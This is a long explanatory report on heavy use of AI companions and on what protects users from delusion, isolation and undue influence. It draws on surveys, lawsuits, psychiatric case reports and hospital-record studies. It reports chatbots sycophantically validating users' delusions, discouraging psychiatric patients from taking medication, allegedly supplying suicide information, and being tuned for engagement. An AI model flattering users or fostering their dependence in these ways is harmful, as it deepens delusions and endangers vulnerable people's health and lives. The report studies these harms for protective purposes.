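# What protects heavy users of AI companions from delusion, isolation and undue influence

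## What AI companions are and when dependence on them is harmful

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies make chatbots for this purpose. Replika gives each user a virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI lets users design characters and talk with them. Other people use general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude in the same way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) applies the term to any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Defining companions by use matters because a rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce until 3 a.m. every night.

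Most users come to no obvious harm. A few who talk to a companion for hours a day have developed false beliefs, withdrawn from the people around them, or let the chatbot steer major decisions. Some of the reported cases ended in suicide.

### The features that matter

Nearly all current AI companions run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce plausible replies. They are available at any hour and, unlike a friend who gets tired or has to go to work, will keep replying for as long as the user keeps typing.

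Most companions also have a persona. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* lists human-like avatars, customizable personalities and long-term memory as common features. A persona encourages anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but still worried about what would happen to it if the user could no longer write. Memory across chats strengthens this tendency, since a companion that brings up last week's job interview seems to have been thinking about it. Voice adds tone and timing, and it lets people who cannot type use companions. Curio, for example, sells stuffed animals that talk with children as young as three.

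Psychologists use the term "parasocial relationship" for a person's one-sided emotional tie to someone who does not know them, such as a television host. The term predates AI companions and fits them imperfectly, because they reply to the user.

The remaining feature comes from training and is harder to see. Once a language model can write fluently, developers collect pairs of replies to the same message and ask people which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that such training can create incentives to shape what users believe. It can also produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless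 of the truth.

Training a chatbot on human ratings can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into near-constant agreement. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r$ is a reply's score. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. The fitted scores then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. Training favors high-scoring replies but penalizes the chatbot for drifting from its earlier behavior. If that penalty has weight $\beta$, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by $e^{0.405/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 58, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees about 98% of the time.

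The numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum. Raters also like correct answers, which counteracts the lean toward agreement when they can check an answer, as in arithmetic. Because they can't check whether a stranger's husband really is controlling, the lean is probably counteracted least in the kind of conversations people have with companions.

Commercial goals can push in the same direction. The developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement, or how much people use it, according to Knox and colleagues. They compare satisfying a user's immediate wish to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

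### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use run from 4% to about 80%, mostly because researchers ask different questions of different age groups. The low figures come from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of adults say they ever use one for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. These uses are much more common among younger adults. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts them at 20% for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship among people aged 18 to 29, compared with 2% and 1% among those 65 and over. In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI*, 12% of US teenagers in autumn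 2025 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation.

Broader questions produce much higher estimates of AI companion use. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the figure at 27% of US adults online, but its list of social and personal uses includes amusing oneself. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and 52% used one a few times a month or more. The survey instructions told them to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion. Electronic Specifier reports an Autonomy Institute figure of four in five for British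 18-to-24-year-olds.

Surveys that ask people why they use chatbots may also undercount companion use. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Stanford researchers. Just under 12% named companionship as their main motive, but slightly over half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Pew's figures are probably the better guide to how many adults knowingly seek companionship from a chatbot. None of these figures measures how many people talk to a companion for hours a day, the group most at issue.

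### From frequent use to harmful dependence

An invented case illustrates the difference between frequent use and harmful dependence. Marta, a nurse on night shifts, uses a chatbot every day for recipes and Spanish practice, which is frequent use. After a breakup she starts telling it about her bad nights, feels calmer and goes to sleep. This is emotional reliance, which means turning to a chatbot for comfort and to manage one's feelings. By spring she cannot calm down after a quarrel without it, asks it about every decision and ignores her sister's calls, which is emotional overreliance. She tries to stop, but after two restless days she goes back to it for longer sessions than before, a pattern that looks like addiction. Then she misses shifts and gets a formal warning, and her sister stops calling. This is harmful dependence, which means overreliance together with actual damage to health,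 relationships, work or grasp of reality.

Nguyen and colleagues say reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy. They have good reason not to define it by hours of use. When someone takes factual advice from a chatbot, overreliance has a fairly clear test, which is whether the person accepted a wrong answer. Comfort has no such test, and nobody can say how many minutes of it are too many. The Stanford researchers likewise found that people who used Character.AI intensely, and took pride in it or found it meaningful, scored well on well-being.

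Addiction does not fit neatly on this ladder. The word implies loss of control, a need for increasing amounts, distress on stopping, and relapse, and it is unsettled whether it applies to bonds with chatbots. There are some signs that it might. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes spikes of negative posts in a Character.AI forum during outages, with some users reporting symptoms of withdrawal. But a person who defers to a companion on every important choice is overreliant even if they never feel a craving.

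Overreliance also falls short of harm in many cases. In donated Character.AI and Replika chats that were not pure role-play, Nguyen and colleagues found behaviors related to overreliance in 63.2% of conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. Transcripts probably miss some harm, since a user may lose a job and never mention it in the chat. Knox and colleagues set a demanding standard for harm, comparing the user's life with what it would have been without the companion and with what it would have been with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion that cheers up a lonely man can still harm him if a better one would have cheered him up without discouraging him from seeing his friends. Nobody can observe either alternative life directly, so judgments of harm depend heavily on comparisons between groups.

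### Three harms that can come apart

The harms that most worry clinicians and families are delusion, isolation and undue influence. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot build up the user's confidence in a false belief over a series of conversations. AI-associated psychosis is a broader term for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. It describes a pattern and is not a diagnosis or proof that the chatbot caused the symptoms. Isolation is the loss of contact with other people. Undue influence bypasses or overwhelms a person's own judgment, usually by exploiting trust or dependence. Among humans, it can be part of coercive control, a pattern of isolation, monitoring, rules and threats that one person uses to take away another's freedom.

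Delusion, isolation and undue influence often make one another worse, but each can occur alone. An engineer may become certain, after weeks of chat, that he has refuted relativity, while still seeing his friends and making his own decisions. A widower may hold no strange beliefs and run his own affairs, but stop going to his bridge club because evenings with an AI companion are easier. A student with plenty of friends and a sound grasp of reality may abandon her degree because a companion she trusts has urged her to every night. A weekly dinner with friends would help the widower a lot, but it might not help the engineer, because he already sees his friends.

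### What users get from companions

Many users say that companions help them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 59% of the people it counted as social users of AI agreed that it gives them the support they need. In comments the center collected, one respondent wrote that AI "does not judge me", and another that it "is always on standby". Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users credited companions with easing loneliness and even suicidal thoughts.

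The average effect of chatbots on loneliness looks small. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 10% said chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% said chatbots had worsened it, 45% saw no change and 40% had never used one. These answers are self-reported, and a person can feel well supported while their circle of friends shrinks. Still, someone who gets through bad nights with a companion's help would lose that help by quitting, so a good protection would lower the odds of harm without taking the help away.

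### Protective factors and where they lie

A protective factor lowers the chance or severity of harm among people who face a risk. For someone driving on an icy road, a seat belt is a protective factor, a dry road would be the absence of a risk factor, and surgery after a crash would be a treatment. If loneliness makes harmful dependence more likely, telling a lonely man that sociable people do better doesn't help him. A brother who phones every Sunday and asks what the chatbot has been telling him might help, even before anything has gone wrong.

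To show that a factor protects, researchers have to compare heavy users who have it with heavy users who lack it:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{heavy use, factor}) < P(\text{harm} \mid \text{heavy use, no factor})$$

Comparing the whole population can mislead, because people with close families may simply use companions less.

Such factors can lie in the person, the surroundings, the product or the model. Personal factors include knowledge and habits, most importantly reality testing, which means checking a belief against evidence or other people's judgment. Children often know less about AI than they think. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 and found that only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Among those who said they knew a lot about how AI works, only 37% knew this.

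The people around a user (family, friends, teachers and clinicians) can help only if they hear about the problem. In that survey, 33% of the children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot told a trusted adult.

The product is everything a company builds around the language model, such as age checks, time limits, memory settings and messages that draw users back. The model writes the replies. For example, among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support. The two need separate treatment because one model can run inside many products and its replies may change as a conversation grows. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a single supportive reply can be fine, while a long series of replies that encourage withdrawal from other people is a danger. Detecting such a series takes a multi-turn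 test, which examines a chatbot over a long conversation.

### How strongly evidence can support a protection

The weakest support for a claim comes from analogies or individual cases. If a man's delusion collapsed after a friend questioned it, friends may protect against delusion, but nobody knows how many other friends tried and failed.

Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Lonely children may turn to AI, or heavy use may crowd out friends, and the survey cannot show which explanation is right. Apparent protective factors are hard to interpret for the same reason. For example, people who keep up their friendships may have been less vulnerable to begin with.

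Randomly assigning people to conditions deals with that problem, because the groups then differ on average only in what the experiment changes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and a difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the chatbot.

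This result supports abstinence, and it is better evidence about cause than a poll of satisfied users. But 84.4% of the participants used AI most often for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about people who depend on a companion for comfort. An abrupt end can itself harm them. Nguyen and colleagues note that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

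## Reported crisis cases and what ended them

Individual cases are weak evidence that something protects people, but a detailed account shows what happened to someone's sleep, work and friendships, and what was going on when they stopped believing something false.

These accounts vary in reliability. A lawsuit complaint gives one side's version, written by lawyers to win the case, and a survivor's interview depends on memory. A chat log is stronger evidence, at least of what the chatbot wrote.

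### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had for a couple of years asked ChatGPT about things like weight loss and whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that the conversation drifted to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, the chatbot replied that this was probably a good thing because it gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient. He said he had no history of mental illness.

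According to Longmore, in *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT for "reality checks", but it reinforced the delusion instead. He also warned government agencies in the US and Canada, and when nobody answered, he began to feel less certain. After about three and a half weeks, exhausted, he opened a new chat with Google's Gemini and asked it precise technical questions. Gemini eventually told him that the discovery was impossible. He took this back to ChatGPT, which then said that none of it was real.

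A reality check is of little use unless the answer could go against the person asking. ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks for weeks, so another yes from it was almost no evidence that he was right. Gemini may have done better because it was a different model, because Brooks started with an empty chat, or because he asked narrower questions. His case therefore supports getting an outside opinion more than it supports using Gemini in particular. Some members of the support group he later helped start told NPR about unsettling encounters with Gemini and with Claude.

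After his delusion ended, Brooks had suicidal thoughts and felt intense shame. He is now in therapy. Anyone who helps a friend out of such a delusion may need to watch over them most closely just afterwards.

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. His suit is one of a group alleging that the company released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, too early and despite internal warnings about sycophancy and manipulation. In a reply quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward "real-world support".

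### Deaths that led to lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, died by suicide after prolonged use of Character.AI. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Mondaq reports that a federal court let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward in May 2025, but left open whether a chatbot counts as a product. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the suit never established what part the chatbot had played in his death.

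Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say he first used ChatGPT as a homework assistant, according to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025). He then began telling it about his life, and the complaint says it moved into "the role of confidant and therapist". The parents' central allegation, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports, is that the chatbot gave him information about suicide and deepened his hopelessness, where a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that the company already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it to end conversations about self-harm.

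The protection that the Raines say was missing is an interruption by the product itself. The case cannot show whether an interruption would have saved their son. He might have gone to another app or told someone.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police say he killed her and then himself in early August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Hagens Berman, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, says he spent hundreds of hours with the chatbot in the months before the deaths, and that it repeatedly affirmed delusions related to his mental illness. So even the plaintiffs' side attributes his delusions partly to mental illness. If their account is right, living with a relative did not protect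 him, and it put her in danger because he had come to see her as part of the threat against him.

A more recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas unprompted. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the conversations led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family had seen no reason to intervene, and his father says "We were not worried" in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

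Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding. In February 2026 a California judge joined twelve of them, including Brooks's, the Raines' and the one over Adams's death, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him in the proceeding. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

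Soelberg's estate has a separate suit in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it, ruling that the existence of a state court case was not sufficient grounds. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to build dependency. None of the rulings so far decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

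### Patients whose doctors published the case

Psychiatrists have described a few patients in more detail than a newspaper or a complaint can, and in two cases they read the chat logs.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old medical professional they treated at the University of California, San Francisco. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but she had never been psychotic. She had worked with language models and understood how they work. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o and began to wonder whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

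The log of that night is more mixed than most press accounts of such cases. She pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours afterwards she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tried several antipsychotic drugs and gave her sleep medication. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

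Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep because of air travel and again believed she was in contact with her brother. She spent three more days in hospital and went back on the antipsychotic.

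Too many things changed between her recovery and her relapse to identify one cause, but sleep loss came just before both episodes. The second episode began while she was using a chatbot she found less pliable, so a firmer model was not enough to protect her.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the chatbot interfered with treatment more directly. A 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had barely improved. His parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive. A peer-support worker, whom the clinic employs to build trust with patients, traced his secrecy to the several hours a day he was spending talking to a chatbot he called Noah,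 "the only person that understands me". Noah had repeatedly agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

With his and his parents' agreement, the team switched him to a long-acting injection so that he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. They told him they were worried that Noah's advice to stop the medication had put his health at risk, but did not argue with him about whether Noah was right. Over about three months, his conviction weakened, he went to more in-person groups, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him. His stability closely tracked the injections, which suggests that the medication accounted for much of his improvement.

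Medication explains less in a British case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and sleeping about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT had praised his "spiritual awakening", and the transcript shows it discouraging him from taking the antipsychotic that the hospital had prescribed. It had also given him some sensible advice, such as to sleep enough and not to quit his job without a plan.

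Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks on the antipsychotic, then relapsed into a milder high mood. He recovered during a voluntary hospital stay, while refusing the antipsychotic. By then he had stopped taking psychedelics, was sleeping again and had little contact with chatbots. Shah and Morrin think the recreational drugs more likely caused the episode and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

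### How the episodes ended

Outside contradiction worked for Brooks partly because his belief was about mathematics, and an expert or another program can show that a code remains unbroken. Moderators of Brooks's support group told Harrison Dupré that scientific delusions are easier to disprove than spiritual or conspiratorial ones. "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" Brooks asked about religious beliefs. A woman who believes that spirits speak to her through ChatGPT can't test that belief by asking another chatbot a technical question, as Brooks did with Gemini.

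Sometimes events contradict the user's belief. Adam Thomas, a 36-year-old from Oregon with lifelong behavioral problems after surgery on a childhood tumor, spent months following an "internal compass" that ChatGPT had encouraged him to trust. It led him to a tiny desert town, where he ran out of money and locked his keys in his van. He told Longmore that, lying in a sleeping bag he had found, he asked himself why the mission had dragged him "into nothing". He got home with a relative's help. This is too dangerous to recommend as a protection, since by his own account he had done things along the way that could have killed him.

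News stories about other people freed at least two men from their delusions. James, who lives in upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT, which he believed was sentient, from OpenAI. He recognized himself a few paragraphs into a *New York Times* article about Brooks. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer and father of four, had talked with ChatGPT through a headset for up to twenty hours a day and was sleeping less and less. It had told him he was "the only person" qualified to make certain discoveries. Then he saw Brooks on CNN, describing a chatbot that made very similar claims. These stories may have worked differently from Gemini, because even someone who still believes in his discovery will find it hard to believe he was singled out once he learns that a chatbot told someone else much the same thing.

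However, people seem to recognize themselves in another person's case only when it closely matches their own. Anthony Tan writes in *Surviving AI Psychosis* that he knew about Setzer's death while he was building a moral theory of everything with ChatGPT, but didn't connect it to his own use because that felt intellectual rather than emotional. Even a close match is often not enough. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that for every email he gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from someone still in a spiral who insists that Brooks had been onto something.

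Tan got help through his friends. He had told a few of them about his philosophy project but not how far it had gone. In December 2024 he sent them paranoid messages, and several phoned him. His roommate and a friend persuaded him to go to hospital. He later learned that he had gone two weeks there without sleeping. His delusions faded only as sleep returned, with medication. He acknowledges other triggers: exams, several sleepless nights beforehand, a cannabis edible and a milder breakdown earlier in his life.

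The British patient's partner and a friend also brought him to the emergency department. In both cases, the people around the user succeeded by getting him medical care, and there is no sign that they argued him out of the belief. Arguing has worked less well in these cases. Dex, the pseudonym of another founder of the support group, tried for months to get through to his wife, who believed she was talking with spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. He still wonders "what is the thing that will pierce it", and they are now divorcing.

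Friends and relatives also have to know that something is wrong. James's friends had heard only that he was excited about an AI project. Tan withheld the details because he wanted to perfect his ideas first. Asking someone in this position what the chatbot has been telling them and how they have been sleeping would probably help more than asking whether they use AI too much.

Hospital care restores sleep, adds medication, stops recreational drugs, and often cuts the user off from the chatbot. This combination was effective in the published cases, but it is hard to tell which part helped. No case here isolates the effect of losing access to the chatbot. The British case comes closest, but the restriction there coincided with sleep and abstinence from drugs. Removing the chatbot may also come too late, since Brooks says some people are "so deep in it that they don't need ChatGPT anymore".

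No episode is reported to have ended because the person knew how the technology works. Such knowledge also didn't prevent episodes in the San Francisco patient, who had worked with language models; Nicholls, who wrote software for a living; or Tan, whose master's thesis was about how people become attached to AI companions. It may keep some people from ever having an episode, but those people would not appear in case reports.

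### Peer support and the missing failures

Many survivors meet through the Human Line Project, which the Canadian Etienne Brisson founded after a relative spent three weeks in hospital, convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Its online support group has around 200 members, according to NPR. Some have been through a spiral themselves, and others are relatives or friends of someone who has. Members talk in text channels and on weekly calls, share pictures of their pets and remind each other to go outdoors. The group does not claim to offer therapy.

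At first, people in the middle of a crisis could join the group freely, and several posted long AI-written messages about their delusions or argued that the delusions were real, so moderators now meet applicants by video first. New members each write an introduction, and reading the others' introductions shows them how similar their stories are. Relatives have a separate channel because hearing someone speak fondly of a chatbot can be painful for a person whose marriage has just ended over one. Some members relapse for a few days, and moderators follow up to tell them they can return.

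James values the group because its members disagree with him and take time to answer, which ChatGPT never did. These differences might plausibly protect against relapse. But Brisson and Brooks both say they have had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt. In a group that admits mainly doubters, many members will recover even if the group does nothing to help them.

The same problem affects every ending described above, and a hypothetical example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose 1,000 people in spirals put their beliefs to a second chatbot, and this ends the spiral for 100 of them. If 50 of those 100 later tell a journalist, but only 9 of the other 900 do, the method will have worked in about 85% of the cases journalists hear about, but for only 10% of the people who tried it.

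The real imbalance could be larger or smaller, but many cases certainly go unreported. The Human Line Project has collected nearly 250 accounts of harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. Many of them would have been ill without a chatbot. Lawsuits skew the reported cases in the opposite direction, because families sue after the worst outcomes.

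*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, is more systematic but has the same selection problem. It reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on a grand theory, with the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". Several came to think it was alive. Some contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and participants reported lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Nine volunteers and no comparison group are not enough to establish which of these features makes a spiral more likely. The interviews do suggest that many such users would say no if a doctor asked whether they had an AI companion, because they had started using the chatbot as a tool for work.

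### Asking about chatbots and agreeing on a safety plan

Clinicians have therefore proposed more specific questions. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, for what purpose, how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest asking how many hours a day the patient uses the chatbot, whether they rely on it for emotional support, and whether they keep the conversations secret. They recommend these questions especially when a young patient who spends a lot of time online seems not to respond to medication. In the case they describe, the clinic might otherwise have concluded that the drug had failed, when the patient was actually not taking it as prescribed.

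If the answers are worrying, the next step is a digital safety plan, an agreement between patient and clinicians about how the patient will use chatbots. Under his plan, the 19-year-old would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for brief supervised tasks, and look for support mainly in an in-person group for people with social anxiety. The group matters because the plan would otherwise have taken away his only confidant without replacing it. In weekly sessions over four weeks, he also learned that chatbots are sycophantic programs, not sentient clinicians.

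The British hospital went further and banned ChatGPT while the patient was acutely ill. Shah and Morrin recognize that this limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They defend the ban as proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use at the time, and because it was temporary and regularly reviewed. After he recovered his judgment, the restriction continued only with his consent. Nothing in the case would justify a ban on a healthy adult who talks to a companion every evening.

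No one has yet tested whether such plans work. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that they extrapolated from general principles about helping patients keep to their treatment. Deleting the chat history may also need reconsidering. It removes material that a patient might return to at night, but Pierre and colleagues and Shah and Morrin learned much of what they know from such logs. Before the history is deleted, a clinician could ask to read it or help the patient store a copy with someone the patient trusts.

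## Clinical records and collected reports

Hospital records include milder cases than lawsuits and news stories do, as well as patients who found a chatbot useful. But they show chatbot use only if a doctor or nurse happened to write it down.

### Two searches of hospital records

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues later looked for such cases in the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric service, which covers about 1.4 million people. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes the search, which included more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of ChatGPT's name, which they got from ChatGPT itself. They found 181 notes on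 126 patients, and two of the researchers independently read all 181.

Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients. The most common harm was worsened delusions, which affected 11 of them. Six patients had asked about ways to hurt themselves or had suicidal thoughts that the chatbot seemed to worsen, and five with eating disorders had used it to fixate on calories. A few others became more manic, or used it compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

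The researchers' summary, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, concludes that some patients would probably benefit from using chatbots less or not at all. The clinical notes don't support a much stronger claim. They contain nearly as many patients with apparently helpful use as with harmful use, and in both groups the judgment depends on what a patient mentioned and how a clinician interpreted it. Østergaard himself goes further in Aarhus University's *New research*, calling chatbots risky for anyone with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

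The second search took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 people received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis, meaning chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychotic symptoms.

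That rate is about a fifth of the Danish one, mostly because the Vanderbilt team counted only patients with a psychotic diagnosis. The Danish rate falls to 0.020% if it includes only the eleven patients with worse delusions.

The Vanderbilt team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes two comparison groups drawn from the same keyword search. One was 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots for neutral purposes, and the other was 28 whose delusions featured AI although their notes recorded no chatbot use. Three raters read the notes and sorted the AI psychosis cases by the chatbot's role. In 18 cases it was an "amplifier" that reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. In six it was the "object" of the delusion, and in only three a "catalyst" that set off symptoms in someone previously well. At most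 one case fitted the remaining category, "co-author", in which patient and chatbot develop a harmful story together. Allan Brooks's theory of mathematics looks like a clear example of this category, which may be rare among patients or hard to recognize without a chat log.

Most of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7%) were having their first psychotic episode, according to Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*. The share was 17.6% among the neutral users (p = 0.006) and 28.5% among those with AI-themed delusions (p = 0.03). These groups are small, and the 17.6% is three of 17 people. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger. They did not differ significantly from the others in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, but a comparison this small could easily miss a real difference.

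Julia Sheffield, a psychologist on the Vanderbilt team, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, raises another possibility: doctors interview first-episode patients at greater length and so record more chatbot use. This could produce the pattern the researchers found. For example, a new patient and one who has been coming for ten years may both believe an AI is sending them messages. If the doctor asks only the new patient about chatbots, that patient may end up in the AI psychosis group and the other in the comparison group.

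Twenty-four of the 28 cases (86%) came after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024, although that period makes up only about 57% of the months searched. Sycophancy might explain the excess, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of the problem.

### Reports from users and relatives

Neither search includes people who never see a psychiatrist. Some of them appear in a third data set, the accounts that the Human Line Project, the support group for survivors and relatives, collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) at King's College London analyzed 185 of these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Users wrote 95 about themselves, and people close to a user, mostly parents, siblings, children and partners, wrote the other 90. A pair of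 raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements.

The raters found delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). In 50 of these (49.0%), the writer described the chatbot validating the belief. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Isolation came up in 56.8% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20.0%), just ahead of creativity and leisure. About two thirds of the reports concerned ChatGPT, and only one concerned Replika.

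It is hard to tell from a short written account whether someone was deluded. The raters' agreement on delusions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on recovery was only 0.35.

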